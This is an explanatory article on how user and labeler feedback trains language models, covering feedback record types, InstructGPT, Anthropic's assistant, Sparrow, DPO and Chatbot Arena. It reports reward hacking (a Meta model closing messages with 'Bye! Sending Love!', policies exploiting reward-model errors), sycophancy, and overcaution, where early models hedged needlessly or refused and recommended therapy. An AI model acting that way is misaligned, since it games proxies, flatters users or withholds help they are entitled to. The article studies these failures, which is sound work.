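# User feedback on model outputs as training data for language models

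## What a feedback record contains

Developers use user feedback on model outputs as one source of training data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot. Users give feedback when they pick the better of two answers, press a thumbs-down button, paste a suggestion into a file, or complain in the next message. The company can record the request, the model's output and the user's reaction, and then use many such records to change the model so that its answers suit people better. Early work relied on people recruited to judge outputs. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, lists studies from 2019 and 2020 in which people ranked summaries, and a 2022 study in which they ranked answers to instructions. Users of finished products now supply similar judgements during ordinary use.

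### Where feedback enters training

A language model predicts text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the model as a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts slightly as the model works through its examples. Given the words "Instead of turning left, she turned", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and predicts again. Since several continuations are usually plausible, the model picks partly by chance, and the same question can produce different answers. A developer collecting feedback can therefore run one request twice and ask a person which result is better.

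In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It becomes fluent, but it may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues explain in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) that either people or other AI systems can write these responses. In the last stage, optimisation against feedback, the model produces answers, people judge them, and training makes well-received kinds of answer more likely and badly received kinds less likely.

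According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is the usual reason for collecting feedback instead of just writing more good examples.

Researchers call the model at this last stage the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The term refers to the model as a probability distribution over outputs, given an input. Developers commonly keep a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, and add a KL penalty during training that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. This limits how much a batch of feedback can change the model.

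### The input, the output and the reaction

*Bridging the Gap* represents feedback with a function that takes an input *x* and one or more outputs *y*, and returns some feedback *f*. A feedback record is one stored instance, (*x*, *y*, *f*), where *f* can be a number, a ranking or a written complaint. The survey describes the single function as a simplification, because two people may react to the same output in contradictory ways. It is therefore safest to read a record as one person's reaction on one occasion.

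The input *x* has to include the conversation history, because an answer makes sense only in light of what came before it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes work at Meta, uses up to ten turns of history per record. When a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, Anthropic keeps the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?* In OpenAI's Playground, a page where developers try out models, a user who presses thumbs-down can share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

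Coding records contain even more. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from individual Copilot users who had not opted out. The data includes the suggestions the user accepted or modified, any thumbs ratings, the code around the cursor, file names, the project's structure and how the user navigates it.

Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat. This is a sensible protection, but it means that even a long record may lack a document the answer depended on.

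### One request in six forms

Suppose a tenant asks a model to shorten a 200-word email to her landlord about a broken boiler to about 50 words. Near the end of the email, she mentions that she can let a plumber in only on Thursday. The model produces two candidates, or alternative outputs to the same input. Answer A is 40 words long and leaves out Thursday, while answer B includes Thursday but is 90 words long. Ranking two candidates is the same as choosing between them, so the example also includes answer C, which is the original email with a few words cut.

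The input *x* is the same in all six records below.

| Form | Output *y* | Feedback *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choice | A and B | B is better than A |
| Ranking | A, B and C | B first, A second, C third |
| Binary vote | B | Thumbs-up |
| Accept or reject signal | A | The tenant inserts A into her draft |
| User edit | A | A with "I am at home on Thursday" added |
| Follow-up message | A | "You left out that I'm only home on Thursday" |

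A developer learns from the **paired choice** that one person preferred B to A on this request, but not whether B was any good. Here, B misses the requested length by a wide margin. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every candidate may be wrong. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in a post called *Stupid Feature*, that ChatGPT kept making him choose between two bad answers.

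A paired choice also doesn't record how answers to different requests compare. If A loses to B, and another answer loses a comparison for a request about fruit, both get the same label, "rejected". Bansal and colleagues showed people rejected answers from different comparisons, each with its own instruction, and found that they could sometimes still pick the better one.

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the record also omits the strength of the preference and the reason for it. A scale from "much better" to "slightly better" captures the strength, although developers often reduce the ratings to a win or loss before training. Omitting the reason does more harm. The tenant preferred B because it kept the detail about Thursday, but B is also longer, so her choice fits "keep the facts" and "write more" equally well.

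A **ranking** helps a little with this. It contains three comparisons (B over A, B over C, A over C), and since the longest answer came last, a preference for longer answers no longer explains the whole order. The ranking is still a relative judgement, so it doesn't show whether any of the three answers was useful.

A **binary vote** rates one answer by itself. The thumbs-up on B suggests that the tenant found it good enough, which the paired choice could not show. The vote carries no information about A, which she may never have seen, and it reduces tone, length and accuracy to one of two values. A developer also can't assume that the better-rated of two answers would win a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the scores annotators gave to answers side by side often disagreed with the scores they gave one at a time.

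An **accept or reject signal** comes from what the user does with the output. It is a kind of implicit feedback, which the developer infers from ordinary use without asking for a rating. This is useful because few users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and, as *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) notes, asking them for ratings too often can lower their satisfaction. Inserting A shows that the tenant thought it worth having at that moment. If she then notices the gap and adds the missing sentence, a record that stops at the insertion will still count A as a success.

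A **user edit** records how the user repaired the output. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses email drafting as an example and shows that a single edit can serve in three ways. The edited text and the original form a preference pair, with the edited text preferred. The edited text is also a sample of good writing for the model to imitate. The amount of change is a score to minimize, which is zero when the user changes nothing, called an empty edit in the paper.

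Each of these readings can mislead. People often stop editing once a text is good enough, so the edited version may be better than the model's but still far from the best, and a model trained to imitate it would then learn to write mediocre text. Misra and colleagues compute the cost from the number of small pieces of text that the user inserts, deletes or replaces, which doesn't measure how much an edit matters. The Thursday sentence counts as a minor correction, though without it the plumber may turn up on the wrong day.

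In a **follow-up message**, the user can say what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort such messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and supplies the correction, or asks for something that was missing. The tenant supplies the correction.

Feedback records can be hard to interpret. A person or program must first decide whether a message is feedback at all, since "now translate it into Polish" is just the next task. The next step is to decide whether a complaint applies only to that user or to users in general. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. That preference is worth remembering for this user, but training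 the model to give everyone vegan pasta would be a mistake. The complaint about Thursday does generalise, because almost anyone who asks for a shorter email wants it to keep the essential facts.

### Labelers and users

These reactions come from either labelers, whom a developer pays to judge outputs under written instructions, or users, who judge answers to their own requests.

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) describes a task in which a labeler reads a prompt and two responses, then sets a slider between 1 (A is much better) and 8 (B is much better). The slider has no midpoint, so a labeler who sees a tie must still lean one way by choosing 4 or 5. Labelers are supposed to think about which response they would like to receive.

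A labeler has to imagine the user's situation. A careful labeler would notice that A leaves out Thursday, but cannot know how the tenant gets on with her landlord or whether the 50-word limit was strict, and never has to send the email. Misra and colleagues argue that users' edits can be expected to be of reasonable quality because users need the result for their own purposes, whereas labelers' comparisons typically need checking. Han and colleagues worry that labelers apply guidelines that researchers wrote, while ordinary users may care about other things.

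I would be wrong, though, to treat the user as simply the better judge.

The tenant can check that the email mentions Thursday. If the model had added a line about the landlord's legal duties, she probably could not have told whether it was correct. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) therefore recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It adds that some outcomes become known later, such as when a customer returns an item or cancels a booking.

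Users also tend to see fewer answers per prompt than labelers do. A chatbot normally shows one answer, though products occasionally show two side by side, as Google does in its AI Studio. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him, in which the texts were so similar that choosing between them could provide little information. He also raises a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers. The concern is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The person who wrote the prompt has more reason than a stranger to reward an answer that flatters them.

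### When nobody reacts

Most answers get no explicit reaction, which doesn't necessarily mean the user disliked them. If the tenant never copies answer A, she may have disliked it, or she may have read it, got the idea and typed her own version.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate two things that a missing copy runs together: whether the user liked the answer, and whether the user was disposed to act on an opinion of it. In their model a copy occurs only when both hold. The answers that nobody copied are then a mixture of three groups:

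- answers that a user disliked and would have copied had they been good;
- answers that a user liked but had no reason to copy;
- answers that a user disliked and would not have copied in any case.

All three groups look the same in the log. A developer who labels them all as failures will mislabel the good answers in the middle group, and will do so more often for some kinds of answer than others. People copy factual answers into their documents but rarely copy a friendly conversation, even one they enjoyed, so these labels would train a model against conversation. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each record without a copy belongs to each group. They assume that people copy only what they like, but a user may also paste a ridiculous answer into a message to a friend.

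### What developers do with the records

Developers can use feedback records to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how well an output will be received. Optimisation produces far more answers than people could judge, so the reward model scores the ones no person has seen. Developers can also update the policy without a reward model, by making B more probable relative to A for the tenant's request or by training on her edited text.

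The remaining use of the records is to help a company decide whether to release a new version, which changes no weights. This often involves an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives users different versions and compares how the users behave. OpenAI has said it launched a ChatGPT update partly because of such results. A reward model can inform the same kind of decision before any user tries the new version, and Han and colleagues propose using theirs to block releases that score worse. It is hard for outsiders to tell how a given click will be used. Lambert observes that some applications train on users' choices while others only use them to compare models.

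For training, it matters which model wrote the outputs. Records are on-policy when their outputs came from the version of the model now being trained, and off-policy when an older version or a different model produced them. If last year's model habitually dropped details, the tenant's complaint is of little use for training a successor that keeps them, and the old records contain no examples of the successor's own bad habits. Old data is easier to collect, however, and *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of feedback methods for image generators, describes the choice as a trade-off between relevance and efficient collection. Lambert notes that, for preference data, practitioners often use "on-policy" loosely, to mean only that the outputs came from the current family of models. Edits don't fit either category neatly, since the model wrote one half of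 the pair and the user wrote the other.

All these uses share a weakness, which is that a click or a thumbs rating stands in for something the developer cannot measure directly, such as whether the email got the boiler repaired. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to stand for. If a reward model has learned from choices like the tenant's to score longer emails higher, the policy can earn higher scores by padding its emails. At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a model to attract heart reactions, and it started closing its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever the score favours. *Bridging the Gap* connects the problem with Goodhart's law, the older maxim that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

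## Ranked answers from paid labelers: InstructGPT

In early 2022 OpenAI's largest language model, GPT-3, could continue almost any text but often failed to do what customers wanted. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. To fix this problem, OpenAI retrained GPT-3 on the judgements of about 40 paid labelers, creating a family of models called InstructGPT.

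*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Labelers write good answers, which OpenAI uses for supervised fine-tuning. Labelers then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Earlier researchers had used this method to train models to summarise text. InstructGPT applied it to whatever OpenAI's customers asked. Most later work follows or simplifies this method.

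### Prompts from customers, judgements from labelers

Most of the prompts came from people using an earlier InstructGPT, trained only on written demonstrations, in OpenAI's Playground. Each time they switched to such a model, they saw an alert that their prompts could be used for training. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' finished products, where informed consent was harder to get. It also removed near-duplicates and personal information, took at most about 200 prompts from any one user, and never split a user's prompts between the training and test sets. Labelers wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT because no one was using such a model yet.

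The three training sets differ in who wrote the prompts and in what labelers then added.

| Training set | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI hired the labelers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened candidates by checking how often their rankings and flags for sensitive text matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and by grading their answers to delicate prompts. Nineteen labelers later filled in a demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

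For each prompt, a labeler scored every answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked the answers. The labeler had to guess what an unseen customer wanted, and could skip a prompt that was too unclear.

Two labelers agreed on which of two answers was better 72.6% of the time. Researchers in the earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other at a similar rate, 73%, on a narrower task. To save money, OpenAI had a single labeler judge most comparisons, which is a bigger problem than the disagreement itself. As a result, we can rarely tell from the data whether nearly everyone would share a given verdict or the next labeler would have reversed it.

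### From a ranking to a reward

A ranking of K answers implies a winner for each of the K(K−1)/2 possible pairs. Suppose the tenant's email from the previous section had a fourth draft, D, and a labeler ranked the drafts B, D, A, C. The ranking yields six pairs: B over D, B over A, B over C, D over A, D over C and A over C. A ranking of nine answers yields 36. OpenAI's 33,207 ranked prompts therefore held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties. The interface encouraged labelers to mark ties, but OpenAI dropped them before training.

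These pairs are less informative than six independent comparisons would be, since draft B appears in three of them and one labeler's mood affects them all. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate observations, the reward model overfitted, memorising its training examples and predicting new ones worse. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their loss. This also took less computation, because the reward model had to be run on each answer only once.

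The reward model itself is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of probabilities for the next word. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters, even for training the 175-billion-parameter policy, because larger reward models were sometimes unstable. The number is the reward *r*, and a formula has to connect it to the labelers' choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

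P(*a* beats *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The sigmoid turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as *a* pulls ahead. Training then looks for rewards that make the labelers' actual choices probable. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log P(winner beats loser) = −log sigmoid(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser))

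Say the reward model gives draft B a score of 1.2 and draft A a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer B with probability 0.73. If the labeler prefers B, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler prefers A, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training would then lower B's score and raise A's, with a stronger adjustment the more wrong the prediction was.

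Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same loss. The formula shares this limitation with the paired choice, which records that B beat A but not whether either was good. OpenAI had to set the zero point separately, by shifting all scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The reward model picked the preferred answer in 72.4% of new comparisons by the labelers whose rankings it was trained on. Labelers agreed with each other about as often, so a better model of the same single-labeler data would probably not have been much more accurate.

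### Reward minus a penalty

In the third step the policy answers customers' prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) estimates from these samples how to change the policy's weights. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the policy gives to answer *y* for some request, and ref(*y*) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. The policy tries to maximise the average, over its own answers, of

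*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*) / ref(*y*))

The second part is the KL penalty, weighted by β, which OpenAI set to 0.02. If training has made an answer 150 times more likely than it was under the reference model, the log of that ratio is about 5 and the penalty is 0.1 points of reward. The policy can therefore move far from the reference model for a modest gain in reward.

Without the reward, the policy would stay close to the reference model and keep imitating the roughly 13,000 demonstrations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, so without a penalty the policy can drift toward strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The policy might also end up producing only a single high-scoring answer.

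Even with the penalty, the models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation after reinforcement learning. Raising β did not fully fix this, and it lowered the reward considerably. Mixing in some of the original pretraining worked better, so that the policy was trained on next-word prediction on ordinary text as well as on the reward model's scores. OpenAI called the models trained with this mixture InstructGPT.

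### The result against GPT-3

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When the researchers put well-chosen examples before each of GPT-3's prompts, labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers in 71% of comparisons. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

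The famous 85% figure overstates the effect of the rankings, because InstructGPT had learned from both demonstrations and rankings, and GPT-3 from neither. The better comparison is with the model that OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time. That is still a large gain, and it required relatively little computation, since training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3.

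Results on other measures were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but had no advantage without that instruction, and it was no better on tests of social bias.

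### Labelers are not the users

The 85% figure comes from labelers, some of whom had also supplied the training data, so OpenAI may have trained the model only to match the preferences of 40 contractors.

Ouyang and colleagues investigated part of this concern. They hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labelers. They also divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. Accuracy at predicting labelers' preferences fell only slightly, from 72.4% for the groups used in training to 69.6% for the group left out. So the model had not just learned individual labelers' quirks. However, the new labelers came from the same two suppliers and did the same job under the researchers' instructions. The results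 therefore show that contractors have similar preferences, but not whether the customers who wrote the prompts share them.

The paper's section on whom the model serves acknowledges that the preferences of labelers, researchers and OpenAI's customers shaped the result. The labelers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room. The customers chose what to ask, but they mostly came off a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's own employees. They may also want different things from the people who use their products. For example, a business might like a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

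InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests how much the researchers' instructions to labelers mattered. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model then learned to score hedging highly.

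In response to the objection, the InstructGPT paper claims only to show that the method can fit a model to one specific group of people for one application, not that this was the right group. It suggests that developers might train models that adapt to the preferences of different groups, though it admits that someone would still have to decide which groups count. This is a fair defence of the method, but the objection still applies to the product, because customers who used InstructGPT got a model fitted to contractors' guesses about what they wanted.

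### Choosing during a live conversation

Anthropic narrowed this gap with an early assistant by letting people judge answers to their own requests. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model about any task they liked. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The workers were still paid labelers who often had to invent something to ask, but they knew what they had meant by their questions.

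Anthropic gave workers little instruction, letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and selected them by the quality of their writing instead of checking their choices. As a result, researchers and crowdworkers picked the same reply only about 63% of the time. Workers also did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

The other difference from InstructGPT was regular retraining. Bai and colleagues had found that reward models become unreliable among answers with very high scores, which are the answers a well-trained policy produces. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against only one of the two. At first the policy's scores rose on both reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other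 did, because the policy had begun to exploit that model's particular mistakes.

A KL penalty is one defence against this, but Anthropic set its weight at only 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. It relied more on fresh data. Roughly every week for about five weeks, it had crowdworkers compare answers from its latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. The reward model's training data therefore included human judgments of the kind of answer that the current policy gives.

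The helpfulness data came in three batches:

- 44,000 comparisons of replies from an initial model that had had no reinforcement learning;
- 52,000 from a setup in which the model wrote several replies, usually 16, and a reward model selected the best;
- 22,000 from the regularly retrained policies.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on 44,000 drawn equally from all three batches, with identical settings. Crowdworkers preferred the second model. This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number, although the test doesn't separate the effect of weekly retraining from that of the 16-reply method.

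The data on harmful requests worked less well because of how the question was designed. Here Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful reply, to explore how badly a conversation could go. The reward model learned what to avoid from the 42,000 comparisons in the first batch. But these included few examples of a thoughtful reply to someone several turns into a harmful conversation, because the workers had always steered away from such replies. The policy learned that refusing was safe, and some early versions recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised others to have people choose the better reply instead.

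### Several options at once: Sparrow

Later in 2022 DeepMind built Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and show its evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, usually showed raters four possible replies to an unfinished conversation, two with web evidence and two without. Raters picked the best reply but did not rank the rest. DeepMind then paired the chosen reply with each of the others, so a choice among four replies gave three pairs, where a full ranking would have given six.

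Unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, these raters read conversations they hadn't taken part in, and a model had usually written both sides. Two raters agreed on the best of three replies 67% of the time. This agreement is stronger than it appears next to OpenAI's 72.6%, because random picks would agree only a third of the time with three options, compared with half the time with two.

DeepMind also addressed two gaps in comparison data. Comparing replies to the same question doesn't train a reward model to judge replies that belong to a different question. Glaese and colleagues therefore added to each pair a distractor, a reply taken at random from another conversation, and trained the reward model to score it below the winner. An ordinary comparison also can't record that even the best reply was poor, so raters could mark all the options as bad. Training then treated an extra option with a score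 of 0 as the winner, which pushed the scores of all the real options below 0.

### Direct preference optimisation

The full InstructGPT recipe is laborious because the developer must train a reward model, keep it in memory beside the policy and the reference model, and generate new answers throughout training. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used algebra to remove most of this work. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the same objective and takes four steps.

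**Solve the objective.** For a single request, the policy should maximise the average of *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*) / ref(*y*)). The best possible policy is

π(*y*) = ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / Z

The formula for the best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by a constant Z so that they add up to 1. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging gives log Z minus the KL divergence between the policy and this formula. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means the policy matches the formula exactly.

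**Turn it round.** Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*) / ref(*y*)) + β log Z

This equation expresses the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it. On its own it is of little use, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could write, which is infeasible to compute.

**Substitute into Bradley-Terry.** Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same request and so have the same Z, which cancels:

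*r*(winner) − *r*(loser) = β log(π(winner) / ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser) / ref(loser))

The loss is again −log sigmoid of this difference, but it no longer includes a separate reward model. It uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to answers already in the dataset. The policy itself now serves as the reward model, so adjusting it to predict people's choices is the same as training it.

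Suppose, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer and about one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, both log-ratios are 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

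As with the reward model, the loss depends only on the gap. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47, even though the policy has become less likely to write the preferred answer. A falling loss shows that the policy separates good answers from bad ones, but not necessarily that it writes more of the good ones.

Each pair changes the policy in proportion to how wrong the policy still is about that pair. In the example, the weight is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate.

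The DPO experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. One task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These are small advantages on small models, and the stronger argument for DPO was that it did at least as well as PPO while being much simpler.

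In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and nobody judges the model's new answers during training, so it lacks the weekly correction that helped Anthropic. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the dataset's answers as the reference model. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a substitute on the preferred answers.

### Do pairs throw information away?

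OpenAI converted rankings into pairs, DeepMind did the same with choices, and DPO accepts only pairs. Tang and Feng (2025) argue in *Beyond Pairwise* that converting people's feedback into pairs distorts it and discards some of it, and they give InstructGPT as an example.

Splitting an InstructGPT ranking of four answers into all six pairs preserves the order, since the ranking can be reconstructed from them, but loses the fact that the pairs came from one judgement. For example, if three answers have rewards of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, Bradley-Terry gives the first a 0.73 chance of beating each of the others. A method that treats the pairs as independent calculates its chance of beating both as 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. The natural extension of Bradley-Terry to several options divides exp(1.2) by the sum of the three exponentials and gets 0.58. The second figure is higher because an answer that beats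 one rival is more likely to beat the other as well. The loss is more serious in the common practice of keeping only the best and worst of several answers, which deletes the ones in between.

Tang and Feng instead train the policy on the whole choice. For a top-two ranking, the policy must predict which answer comes first out of all of them, and then which comes first out of the rest. In the cleanest test of their claim, they compared training methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using the top two of five answers. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model trained with DPO on the pairs implied by each ranking won 38% of comparisons. The model trained with their extended Bradley-Terry method on the same rankings won 48%, which supports their claim.

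Rankings explain only part of their best result, 53%, which also relies on a different formula for choices. This formula considers only the order of the answers, not how far apart their rewards are. It already reached 49% when trained on ordinary pairs, compared with 40% for ordinary DPO. When the benchmark corrects for answer length, the lead over ordinary DPO shrinks to one point, 42% to 41%.

Longer rankings didn't help either. With five answers, using the top three or top four gave slightly worse results on AlpacaEval 2 than using the top two. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to judge and add noise. That would count against asking labelers to order nine answers, but a reward model supplied all the rankings here, so the experiment doesn't show how informative a tired person's choice for seventh place is.

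### Who labels the pairs now

Large companies publish little about their current training data, but a few developers release everything. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three open recipes to find where sycophancy enters training. All three still include a stage that learns from preferred and rejected answers. Tülu 3 (November 2024) and OLMo 3 (late 2025) use DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. SmolLM3, which Hugging Face introduced in *SmolLM3* (2025) as a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, uses anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO.

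Models have mostly replaced paid labelers in ranking answers. The change began early, with *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness from written principles. In Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated the candidate answers. A Korean-language post on the developer site Velog, also titled *SmolLM3*, reports that Hugging Face reused the Tülu 3 pairs and added synthetic ones for reasoning.

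OLMo 3 goes furthest, because no person or model compared the answers in almost half of the pairs used for its DPO stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the 260,000 pairs. A GPT model judged 125,000 of them, and another 10,000 come from longer, partly synthetic conversations. For the remaining 125,000, the developers took one answer from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, and labeled the larger model's answer as the better one.

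This approach is based on delta learning, the idea that a model learns more from the gap in quality between two answers than from the quality of either. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that imitating the stronger model's answers had stopped helping, but that pairing them with deliberately worse ones produced a useful signal again. InstructGPT's rankings were meant to capture what people want, whereas Olmo 3's developers use the same mathematics largely to improve reasoning and benchmark scores.

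Automatic labels are cheap and perfectly consistent, but they make the problem of ambiguous pairs worse. If one model's answers are always preferred to another's, any feature that distinguishes the two models, such as a recurring phrase or formatting style, predicts the preferred answer as well as quality does. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) therefore describes datasets that draw answers from several models, to make it harder for the policy to learn the preference from such superficial features alone.

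## Public votes between two answers: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask a question and choose between two answers. It began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023 and has since changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. Its voters are unpaid and get no written instructions, but they judge answers to their own questions, whereas OpenAI's labelers had to guess what an unseen customer wanted. The site uses the votes to rank models from competing companies. A company can also train a model on the votes, and has a reason to do so if it wants a high rank.

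### What a vote records

A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before pressing one of four buttons to choose either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal don't count towards the ranking, which keeps a company's reputation from influencing the result. The option to mark both as bad records when even the better answer was poor, which an ordinary paired choice leaves out.

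By June 2026, Arena (2026) had counted more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million people using the site each month. Other counts are much lower. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, gave a figure of more than 10 million votes that month, and Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) found 5.8 million on the text leaderboard in April. Arena also ranks image, video and web-design models and collects some votes that don't count towards any ranking, which probably explains part of the gap.

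The public gets only a fraction of these records. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a log from August 2024 that covers 1.8 million battles, the site's term for comparisons. For each, it lists the two models, the vote, the time, the language and the length of the answers, but no text. Researchers can recompute the ranking from this log but can't train a language model on it. Smaller releases do include text, such as a set of 100,000 battles with their prompts and an earlier set of 33,000 conversations. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* also mentions one million user prompts.

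Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the operator tests companies' unreleased models on the site and gives those companies conversation data to help them improve the models, after removing personal information. A company that runs its own model for the site also receives every prompt the site sends to that model, though it doesn't see the votes this way. Companies can also buy detailed analyses of how their models perform, a service that Constantin reports reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months.

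### From votes to a ranking, or to a reward

Arena ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that turned labelers' choices into rewards, but it estimates one score per model instead of one per answer. The scores account for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas a simple win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak ones.

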